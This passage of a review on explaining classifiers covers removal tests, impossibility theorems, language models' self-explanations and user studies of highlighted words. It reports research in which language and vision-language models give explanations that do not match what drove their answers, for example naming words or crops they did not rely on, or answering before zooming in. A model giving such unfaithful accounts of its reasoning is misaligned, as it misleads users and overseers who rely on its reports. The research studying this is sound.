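But ROAR tests what the data contain more than what the original network used. Zhou, Booth and colleagues describe a case where it rejects a correct explanation. Suppose "host" and "posting" always occur together, and a classifier uses only "host", so the correct explanation lists "host". ROAR deletes the word from all the posts, and the new classifier learns to use "posting" and is just as accurate. ROAR therefore rates "host" as unimportant. The opposite error is also possible, because the positions of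 the gaps can reveal the class, as they may have in Carter and colleagues' experiments with 5% of the pixels.

Training the original model on inputs with gaps avoids the need for a second model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. Masked words are normal input for Steerling-8B, so one can measure the effect of removing a word without giving the model input unlike its training data. This makes removal tests more trustworthy for models trained this way, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing classifier trained without gaps.

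### Networks with random parameters

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simpler check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which erases everything it has learned, and computed the saliency map again. If the map looks much the same, it can't be showing what the network learned. They also retrained networks on shuffled labels. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, still traced the outlines of objects.

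Passing this test proves little, because a method that returned fresh random noise for each network would pass easily. Binder and colleagues made this point in 2023 and added that randomising a network's upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Strong signals from the lower layers still tend to have a large effect on the output, so even a good explanation should change only partly. Yona and Greenfeld had argued in 2021 that some of the original failures came from the experiments' tasks rather than the explanation methods.

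LIME passes the parameter randomization test almost automatically, because it uses only the classifier's outputs, and randomizing the parameters changes those. But its crops would still look orderly, because the superpixels follow the outlines in the picture regardless of what the network has learned. Even for a random network, a crop might show a neatly outlined ear.

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, used a related check in a comparison published in November 2026. Instead of randomising the network, they asked for the explanation of a different class and measured how similar the two maps were. The comparison covered 15 gradient-based methods, three sets of photographs and two networks, with nine measures in total. These are five of the methods and five of the measures:

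| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Correlation with output | Top pixel on the object | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.000 | 0.837 | 0.980 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.218 | 0.214 | −0.002 | 0.909 | 0.860 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Integrated gradients, one random baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
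| Integrated gradients, 16 random baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

The correlation compares the summed weights of randomly chosen pixels with the drop in output when those pixels are removed.

Guided Grad-CAM is the clearest case of a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Its highest-weighted pixel lies on the object 91% of the time, more often than any other method's. Yet its weights are unrelated to changes in the classifier's output, and its maps hardly change with the class.

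The tests also disagree with each other. Guided backpropagation has a better deletion score than integrated gradients with a black baseline, although its maps are nearly identical for every class. The insertion score puts the two the other way round. (The figures for the two guided methods come from only one of the two networks, so small differences mean nothing.)

Kavak and Wachinger's own proposal, averaging over 16 random baselines, scores best on four of the five measures, all but the position of the top pixel. But its correlation with the output is only 0.21, where a perfect match would be 1. The removal tests also filled pixels with the dataset's average colour, which doesn't avoid missingness bias. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from the same month, calls measuring faithfulness an open problem because each test relies on its own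 assumptions and the conclusions vary between tasks and models.

### What a weight cannot reveal about nearby inputs

Better measurements can't settle some questions, because the explanation doesn't contain the answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024) for a class of methods that includes Shapley values and integrated gradients.

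The theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is essentially local accuracy, meaning that the weights add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. Linearity means that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the weight it would get on its own.

Suppose a model estimates the probability of a loan being approved from income alone. It gives 0.7 for an applicant who earns 50,000 and 0.2 for the baseline income of 20,000. Completeness requires income's weight to equal the difference, 0.5. Two models could produce these same outputs but behave differently near 50,000. In one, the probability keeps rising beyond 50,000, while in the other it peaks at 45,000 and is already falling at 50,000. Income has a weight of +0.5 in both, but earning slightly more would raise the applicant's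 probability in the first model and lower it in the second. The weight can also change when the model's behavior near 50,000 stays the same, since changing the output at 20,000 to 0.7 would reduce the weight to zero.

The proof extends this to models with many features and to any pair of behaviours near the input. It needs two assumptions:

- The feature can take a range of values around its actual value, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
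- The class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever a model does near the input, it must be able to continue elsewhere in a few straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Suppose a user wants to decide from the weight whether the model behaves in one way or another, for example whether the output rises or falls with income. Specificity is the chance of answering correctly when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem is

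$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the weight can guarantee better.

This result concerns guarantees, and weights might still be a useful hint for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For a very simple family of curves, the sign of the weight gave the wrong direction in at least a quarter of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if increasing a feature slightly would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, no method was clearly better than chance, though the features tested were single pixels, not the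 regions shown in LIME's crops.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their weights describe them everywhere, or to questions about very small changes, for which the gradient is reliable. It doesn't cover LIME either, because LIME isn't complete, but that doesn't make LIME reliable. One can always query the model directly instead. If the output can't change faster than the feature does, Bilodeau and colleagues' formula implies that five random queries are enough to find out, with a probability of 92%, whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 moves the output by 0.01. For ten features at once, this takes about 20,000 queries.

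Shapley values satisfy both completeness and linearity, but satisfying these properties doesn't answer the user's question. Sarpong and Commey misstate the theorem when they summarise it as proving that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem also doesn't directly apply to words, which are either present or absent. But the same point holds for such parts, since two opposite classifiers have the same Shapley values in the three-region example.

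Two other results concern features that go together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that weights for single features fail even for extremely simple functions if the features are correlated, and that weights for groups of features avoid this. For the all-three classifier, such a method could give one weight to the three regions as a group. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument is short. If "host" and "posting" carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on "host", and another run an equally good model that relies more on "posting". A ranking that is faithful to each model has to differ between them, so it isn't stable. The only way out is to leave the order of the two words open. ("Complete" here means that the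 ranking puts every pair of features in order, which is different from the property in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

### When an explanation rules anything out

In a paper first titled *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether a user can learn anything from an explanation about the model's predictions on other inputs. Suppose the user knows the type of model, such as a decision tree. Many trees would have made the same prediction, and the explanation narrows them down to those that would also have received the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this narrowing can rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

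For a linear model, the gradient is highly informative because, together with the prediction, it determines the whole model. If the model can also have wiggles too small to matter in practice, the gradient is uninformative, because a wiggle at the input can give it any value. Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth is limited. A deep enough tree can produce any predictions on a finite sample and then use small extra branches to match the given Shapley values. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help.

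Anchors are if-then rules for which nearly all inputs that meet the condition get the same class. For decision trees of unlimited depth, an anchor is informative only if it has no exceptions. If it holds for only 95% of the inputs that meet its condition, the usual threshold, any finite sample of those inputs could consist entirely of exceptions.

This shows how demanding the definition is. Someone who knows that 95% of the inputs covered by a rule get the same class could reasonably expect the next one to get it too. Günther and colleagues count only what an explanation rules out with certainty, and they leave probable conclusions to future work. Their proofs also cover only tabular data. Words and image regions that are either present or absent resemble one of their favourable examples, in which each feature has only a few possible levels and Shapley values are informative. However, ruling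 out some classifiers is a low bar, and even the Shapley values in the three-region example meet it.

They recommend supplying an explanation together with a fact about the model, such as the maximum depth of a tree or a limit on how fast the output can change. They consider uninformative explanations acceptable for exploring data or finding bugs, where an unjustified conclusion may do little harm, but not for someone who must rely on one to contest a decision.

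## When a language model names the words or image regions it relied on

Nearly all the explanations covered so far come from experiments on the classifier or calculations with its internals. But many people now use a general-purpose language model as the classifier, and such a model can write an explanation itself. For example, a user can ask it to label a film review as positive or negative and to list the words that mattered most. If the model accepts images, the user can ask which region it relied on, and some models crop the region themselves.

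When a language model lists words as important to its answer, it is generating more text, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that removing those words would change the answer. The list may look just like one from LIME, which summarises how the answer changed when words were missing. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) aptly describes a model that lists its important words as "simulating feature attribution methods".

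### One query or thousands

The attraction of asking the model is the price. These are the numbers of queries needed to explain the label of one 18-word sentence:

| Explanation | Queries |
|---|---|
| The model's own list, requested together with the label | 1 |
| The same list, plus one check with the listed words removed | 2 |
| Occlusion (removing each word in turn) | 19 |
| LIME with ten altered copies per word or punctuation mark | about 180 |
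| LIME with the software's default for text | 5,000 |

*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) used the reduced version of LIME on ChatGPT, and one explanation still took about 20 minutes. At that speed, the default version would take nine hours.

Asking a model for an explanation can change its answer. ChatGPT labelled 92% of 100 film-review sentences correctly when it gave only a label and a confidence. It got 88% right when it also had to score every word after answering, and 85% when it had to score the words first. A difference of four sentences in 100 could be due to chance, but accuracy was lower with all four prompts that asked for an explanation than with the one that didn't.

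### ChatGPT's word scores compared with LIME's

Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT give each word a score from −1 to 1 and compared these scores with occlusion and LIME. With the label first, the results were:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Labels changed by removing the top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
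| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

The researchers conclude that ChatGPT's scores could replace LIME's and take less computation. They also tried prompts that asked for only a few top words, which is closer to what users see. But in that test, removing the words ChatGPT listed lowered its confidence by about 0.10, while removing the same number of LIME's top words lowered it by about 0.17.

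The tests were also not sensitive enough to separate good explanations from mediocre ones. ChatGPT didn't provide probabilities, so Huang and colleagues had it write its confidence as a number, and it mostly wrote round ones. Removing a single word left the number unchanged for 54.5% of words when ChatGPT gave the label first, and for 82.6% when it gave the scores first. The sentence "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" got 0.90, and "One of the, movies" still got 0.80. This insensitivity may be why the three methods scored so similarly although they often differed on which words mattered.

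### Asking again without the named words

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) avoids confidence numbers altogether:

1. Ask the model to classify a text, and keep only the texts it gets right.
2. Ask it to list the most important words, such that nobody could determine the answer without them.
3. Replace those words with "[REDACTED]".
4. Ask for the classification again in a new session, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. The list passes if the model can no longer classify the text.

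The new session matters because the model might otherwise change its answer to fit the earlier conversation. Madsen and colleagues tested five models: Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). In the four tasks, the models classified the sentiment of 25,000 film reviews, answered two sets of reading questions (1,000 and 600 items), and judged whether one text follows from the other in 277 pairs.

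No model was reliable across the tasks. The large Llama 2 gave faithful word lists for the text pairs and for the simpler reading questions, where only a person and a place matter, but not for film reviews. The small Mistral did far better than all the others on film reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference to the large Llama 2.

An accurate list can fail this test if the remaining words are enough to produce the same answer, as in the "1 OR 1" problem. A list can also pass by being too long, since the test doesn't limit how many words the model may name.

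Madsen and colleagues also had the models edit a text so that their own answer would change. In one example, the large Llama 2 was asked to make a scathing review of a film about Ned Kelly positive with as few edits as possible, and it rewrote almost all of it. The new version got the label "positive", so it counted as faithful, but it doesn't show which words had made the original negative.

### What newer text models can do

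Newer models do better on tests of this kind. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models make such edits and found that larger models' edits changed their own predictions more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success rate. The edited texts stayed close in meaning to the originals, so rewriting the whole text can't explain the trend.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations help another language model predict what the first will do on other inputs. The second model made its predictions with and without the explanations. Explanations from every model tested improved accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, but even the best corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. Larger models gave more helpful explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but proprietary models showed no clear trend,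 so size may matter less once a model is reasonably capable.

### Whether the answer needs the cropped region

Some vision-language models, which take both images and text, zoom in on part of a picture before they answer. The crop looks like an explanation because it seems to show the reader which region the model used to answer.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, by swapping the crop for a different part of the picture. On V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs, accuracy fell by only 1.05 and 1.64 percentage points, which could be chance. Inserting small errors into the text the models had written while working towards the answer lowered accuracy by 13.09 and 8.20 points. The crops were often poor evidence anyway. GPT-4o, given only the crops, answered correctly for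 59% of DeepEyes's crops and 41% of Pixel-Reasoner's.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, looked at what the models wrote immediately after receiving a crop. They replaced the first crop either with one centred on the object in question or with one that didn't contain it:

| Model | Reported the object when the crop lacked it | Missed the object when the crop showed it |
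|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI (their own model) | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes reported the object almost regardless of what the crop showed. CodeV made the opposite error, although its training had rewarded it for zooming in on the right place.

A possible reason for DeepEyes is that it had already written an answer before it received the crop for 88.0% of the questions, and it nearly always kept that answer. When asked about the colour of a cart, for instance, it wrote that the cart was green, chose that option and only then zoomed in. This can't be the whole explanation for Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV, which answered early for only 21.8% and 8.2% of questions, respectively.

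Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training questions were too easy, because a model that can answer from the whole picture gets its reward whether or not it uses the crop. When they repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the share of irrelevant crops in which it reported the object rose from 51.7% to 100%. They therefore trained FaithTwI on questions that, at that stage of training, it answered better with the correct crop than without it. FaithTwI's low error rates support their suspicion, though its training also included questions with the evidence hidden and a reward for avoiding unnecessary zooms.

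These results show that the answers often didn't depend on the crop, but the region itself may still have mattered, because a model could have used it in the whole photograph, which stayed in view. Testing this requires covering the region in the original picture too, and covering random regions for comparison. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) did this with a model that scored 83.8% on V\*. Covering the regions with the most weight in the model's internal attention map reduced the score to 36.5%, while covering the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7%. The chosen regions clearly mattered, but they were identified from the attention map and not from anything the model wrote.

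In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) applied a similar test to written explanations. They identified the visual details that an explanation cited, used a generative model to change them in the picture, and checked whether the answer and explanation changed accordingly. On 120 questions, they found substantial gaps between the details cited and those that affected the answer.

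A model can answer correctly without citing evidence that supports its answer. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), models received pictures in layers and had to cite the layers behind their answers. With all layers available, 58.7% of answers were correct, but only 9.0% were correct and cited the right evidence. When the layers arrived one at a time, many correct answers came before the layer that was supposed to support them. *SciEGQA* (2025) has a model mark the relevant regions of a scientific document, then asks a second model to answer the question from those regions alone. This tests whether the regions contain the answer, but the first model may still have found it elsewhere.

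Several groups now train models to depend on the evidence they cite. *DeFacto* (2025) rewards a model for answering "unknown" when the relevant region is covered. It also covers irrelevant regions in some pictures, so the model can't treat any mask as a cue for "unknown". *Evidence-RL* (2026) rewards answers that change when the evidence does, and calls this dependence "the capability most absent from current VLMs". DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV are small research models, so their error rates may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

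### Removing parts of a long document

Instead of relying on the model's report, one can remove parts of the input and measure the effect, but this takes a lot of computation when the input is long. For a contract of 2,000 words in 100 sentences, removing one word at a time takes 2,000 queries, each containing almost the whole contract, so the model has to process about four million words. Removing one sentence at a time takes 100 queries and about 200,000 words.

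Larger parts also suit language models better, because a capable model can often guess a single missing word from its context.

A coarse-to-fine search, like the one Knab and colleagues used for images, recovers some of the detail lost by removing larger parts. One could divide the contract into 10 sections and remove each in turn, then do the same with the 10 sentences of the most important section and the 20 words of the most important sentence. That takes 40 queries. The search can miss a decisive clause that appears in two sections, unless it removes several sections at once, as LIME does.

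If the model returns only text, one can ask the same question several times and count how often each answer appears, but this multiplies the number of queries again. For images, *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) reduces the number of parts to test. Its method proposes candidate regions, alters only those, and measures how the distribution of answers shifts. It pools results from several models, so the regions it identifies matter for the question in general and may not be the ones a particular model used.

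### A report or a good guess

Like any human reader, a language model can pick out "superbly" and "wonderful" as the words that make a film review positive without knowing anything about the classifier. A list made this way may be correct, because the classifier probably did respond to those words, and it may pass every removal test. But it would be a guess about what a sensible classifier would use rather than a report of what this one used.

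Some evidence suggests that the models are guessing. When Huang and colleagues put example scores in the prompt, ChatGPT tended to give a word such as "the" exactly the score it had in the examples. In the 2026 study of edits, the larger models' explanations also came closer to the reasons people give. This could mean that larger models describe themselves better, or that they classify more like people and guess accordingly.

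To tell the two apart, researchers need a classifier whose reasons nobody could guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues created such reasons at random in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices, such as between two flats, for 100 invented characters. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, so one might want low ceilings and a noisy street. The training data contained the choices but not the weights. The researchers then asked the models, in separate sessions, how heavily they weighted each attribute.

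The models' stated weights correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, without this training, could only guess, and their correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. So the reports contained information that the models could not have guessed from common sense. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, including for characters whose weights hadn't appeared in that training. But these reports concern general preferences, and a model could report those correctly and still misstate why it made a particular choice.

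A second way to detect guessing is to give the same task to a different model. If that model explains the classifier equally well, the classifier's own explanation is not evidence that it has special access to its workings. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed the hint. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to predict these changes. The Qwen copy was exactly right in 83.4% of cases and the Llama copy in 58.1%.

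The gap suggests that a model has an advantage in explaining itself, though not necessarily because it inspects its own reasoning. The Qwen copy could work out what it would answer without the hint and compare that answer with the hint. Llama also reached 58.1% despite being a different model. Someone who only wants the prediction doesn't need to know where the advantage comes from, and can query a trained explainer once instead of running a removal experiment.

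The wording of the question also needs checking. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) gives models only the picture or only the text and asks whether the missing half would change their answer. The original prompt said that a model would be expected to repeat its current answer if the missing half added nothing, which might have encouraged models to predict no change. The researchers therefore tried four other wordings on two of the models.

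In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B without special training predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although removing it changed about half of its answers. Its full prediction was right in 8.9% of cases. A hint that overrides the question is a shortcut that a sensible reader wouldn't expect, much like the "Posting" and "Host" headers in the forum posts. Li and colleagues advise checking even specially trained models' reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

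## What people conclude from highlighted words

Highlighted words have helped people most with finding a classifier's faults, at least when the classifier relied on a word obviously unrelated to the subject. They have helped much less with predicting a classifier's answers or deciding whether to accept one.

### Choosing the better of two classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between two classifiers that sort forum posts into Atheism and Christianity. Both were support vector machines, which learn a boundary between the classes. One had learned from the original posts, including the email headers with the shortcut "Posting". For the other classifier, the researchers had first deleted many of the words that would be useless outside the forum. They then tested both on 1,638 web pages, half about atheism and half about Christianity:

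| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out forum posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the accuracy on forum posts would choose the original classifier, which did little better than guessing on the web pages.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They knew the basics of religion but weren't machine learning experts. Each saw six posts, with the six most important words for each classifier side by side, and said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Four conditions, with 100 people each, combined two explanation methods (LIME and removing one word after another) with two ways of choosing the posts. People were good at identifying the cleaned classifier in all four conditions, but they did better with LIME than with word removal, and better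 with specially selected posts than with random ones.

### Selecting posts that cover many words

Nobody can read the explanations of thousands of posts, and a random handful may all show the same few words. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore select the posts by a method they call submodular pick:

1. Explain every post, and enter the sizes of the weights in a table with one row per post and one column per word.
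2. Give each word j an importance, $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |w_{ij}|}$, where $w_{ij}$ is its weight in post i.
3. Define the coverage of a set of posts as the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. A word counts only once, however often it appears.
4. Add the post that increases the coverage most, and repeat until the set has as many posts as the user is willing to read.

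Here is an invented example with three posts:

| | posting | host | god | bible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Post B | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Post C | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Importance | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Posts A and B each cover 1.1, and C covers 0.7. If the method starts with A, then B adds nothing because its words are already covered, so the method picks C next. A random pair would be A and B one time in three, and then the user would not see "god" or "bible". Finding the best set takes too long for large collections, but this step-by-step selection always reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best coverage.

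The method works less well for rare faults. The word "Posting" occurs in 22% of posts, so six random posts have a 77% chance of including at least one that contains it. A shortcut found in only 2% of posts would appear in just 11% of such samples. Submodular pick may also miss it, because a word that appears in few explanations usually has low importance.

### Repairing a classifier by deleting words

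In another experiment, Mechanical Turk workers tried to improve the original classifier. Each worker saw ten posts, with ten words for each post, and marked the words that the classifier should stop using. Ten people did this independently, producing ten retrained classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of these, and five more on each of the resulting 50, producing 250 classifiers in the third round.

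Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know these pages existed. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total. The workers removed about 200 words on average with submodular pick and 157 with random posts, and submodular pick produced better classifiers. The workers largely agreed on what to delete. Of the 200 words, at least half of the workers chose 174, and all the workers chose 68.

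This is good evidence that people without technical training can repair a classifier using such lists. But no group worked from a plain list of frequent words, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement required LIME.

### Predicting what the classifier will answer

People can recognise a bad word without understanding how the classifier works. It is harder to predict its answers. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One classifier judged excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. There were two tasks:

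- **New inputs:** Students studied 16 examples with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers to other inputs. Afterwards they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again.
- **Altered inputs:** Students saw an input, the classifier's answer and an altered version of the input. They predicted the answer to the altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer.

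The classifier was wrong on half of the inputs, so a student who always gave the correct label would have predicted its output no better than chance.

For film reviews, students predicted 62.7% of the answers correctly before seeing any explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9.6. The four other methods, including anchors, changed it by between −1.9 and +3.8 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. For the personal data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points, with a margin of error of 8.8. Only a few students tested each method, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit for text.

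The classifier had rated the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. An altered version began "Mostly just bothers" but kept the funny moment. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" large positive weights and "sucks" a weight of −0.23, so a reader could work out that the rating would stay positive. Five of six predictions were right with LIME or one of the other methods, compared with three of six before.

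The other review, also rated positive, was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". Changing three of its words made the classifier rate it negative. LIME had given every word it listed a weight below 0.04, and the surrogate's constant was 0.91, so LIME had failed to find what the rating depended on. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions were right.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer. LIME got the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.8 out of 7, although it had barely helped them make correct predictions. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, so the ratings may be unrelated to how useful the explanations are.

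A global list of the words that influence a classifier across all inputs may help people more than a local list for a single input. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had people edit hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident in its judgment of whether they were genuine or fake. For BERT, popular local explanations didn't help. People did much better with the word weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT across all reviews. To change a review, people need to know the effect of words that aren't in it yet, and a local explanation doesn't include those words.

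### Deciding with the classifier's help

Most users want to make good decisions themselves, and the highlighted words should help them judge when to follow the classifier. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) had people decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The classifier was linear and right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews. Some saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted in shades of blue, which did not show which class each word supported.

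| What people saw besides the review | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The answer and the highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The highlighted words raised accuracy by more than ten points, but mostly because people followed the classifier more often. With highlighting, they agreed with 78.7% of its answers. If they had agreed with that share of its answers at random, regardless of whether the answers were right, they would have been correct in

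$$0.787\times 0.87+0.213\times 0.13=0.712$$

of cases. They were actually correct in 72.5%, so choosing when to agree accounts for little more than one point. They did trust right answers somewhat more than wrong ones, but with the real highlighting this difference wasn't statistically significant.

Lai and Tan also highlighted random words, and people agreed with 73.4% of the classifier's answers, significantly more than when they saw the answers alone. They agreed even more often with the real highlighting, so the choice of words mattered, but part of the effect came from having coloured words on the screen. People also followed the classifier more when they were falsely told it was 50% accurate than when they were told nothing about its accuracy, unless they were also told that this meant 5 right answers out of 10.

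Following the classifier more often was a good strategy here, because people on their own could hardly tell the reviews apart. They would have done best by ignoring the review and always accepting the classifier's answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that nearly all earlier studies with successful explanations had this problem. They therefore chose tasks in which people and the model were about equally good, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

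In the main experiments, about 100 people per condition judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive. The model, a neural network, was right on 84% of them. People saw its answer and its confidence, and in some conditions the words that LIME rated most important were also highlighted in the text. After each review, participants learned whether they had been right, and they earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy.

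For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words. The model's advice helped, but the highlighting did not improve accuracy further. When Bansal and colleagues looked at right and wrong advice separately, they found that highlighting the evidence for the model's answer made people more likely to accept it in both cases, which raised their accuracy when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong.

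These two effects can cancel out even if one is much larger. When a model is right 84% of the time, accepting one percentage point more of its right answers makes up for accepting about five points more of its wrong ones. People who already accept nearly all the right advice have little left to gain, so extra persuasion mainly leads them to accept more wrong advice.

For book reviews, however, highlighting raised people's accuracy by 5 points when the model's advice was wrong. Most people found the model's mistakes easy to see, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught them to be wary. Participants who judged book reviews were also more likely than those who judged beer reviews to say they mostly ignored the model (30% against 23%).

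They tried three ways of making the highlighting less one-sided or more sensible:

- Highlighting the evidence for both classes, in two colours, reduced over-reliance but also made the highlighting less helpful when the model was right.
- An adaptive version highlighted both sides only when the model's confidence was below its median, about 89%. People then agreed less with uncertain advice, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.
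- In another version, one of the researchers picked the most convincing phrases by hand. For beer reviews, 53% of people found these explanations useful, against 38% for the model's own, but their decisions were no better.

When Bansal and colleagues asked how people had used the explanations, about 5% of those who saw any said they had used them to check the model's reasoning, and about 9% said they had used them to read faster. Reading faster is useful, and *HoT* (2025) found a similar benefit with a different kind of text. People checked language models' answers more quickly when the models marked the facts in the question that their answers referred to. But someone who reads only the highlighted parts relies on the software to have chosen the right ones.

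### Newer studies of advice and trust

Recent studies are consistent with this, although several compare highlighting with written explanations. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and people recruited online on decisions about teaching. Highlighting did not significantly change how often people made a mistake after the AI gave a wrong suggestion. With highlighting, the online participants made these mistakes more often than the tutors did, so knowing the subject probably helps people avoid them.

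Written explanations have the same problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied on a model's predictions more when a language model explained them, but much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions. Participants' accuracy hardly changed, as with the beer reviews.

People like written explanations better than highlighted words. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 people both kinds of explanation for a classifier that detects fake reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written reasons much better), the average rating was 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. One participant wanted a short note next to each highlighted word explaining why it was relevant.

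Naveed and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions. The ratings for trust and decision support had a correlation of 0.96, which suggests that people were expressing one general impression. The researchers designed the written reasons to match the cues that people themselves use to spot fake reviews. This makes the reasons easier to follow, but it could also make them convincing even when the classifier relied on something else.

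People can also come to trust a classifier more when it hasn't improved. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), 144 people reviewed a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It listed and highlighted its top five words for each passage. The researchers had deliberately made it treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as evidence for history. Its accuracy was 80% in each of three rounds, but people's estimates rose with each round, whether or not they could correct the classifier's answers or its word lists.

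Honeycutt and colleagues excluded anyone who recognised fewer than three quarters of the classifier's errors, so the remaining participants were attentive. The researchers suspect that these participants gradually came to accept the classifier's way of reasoning. But every group saw the highlighted words, so the experiment can't show whether the words caused the rise.

### Why absurd words are easier to catch than wrong answers

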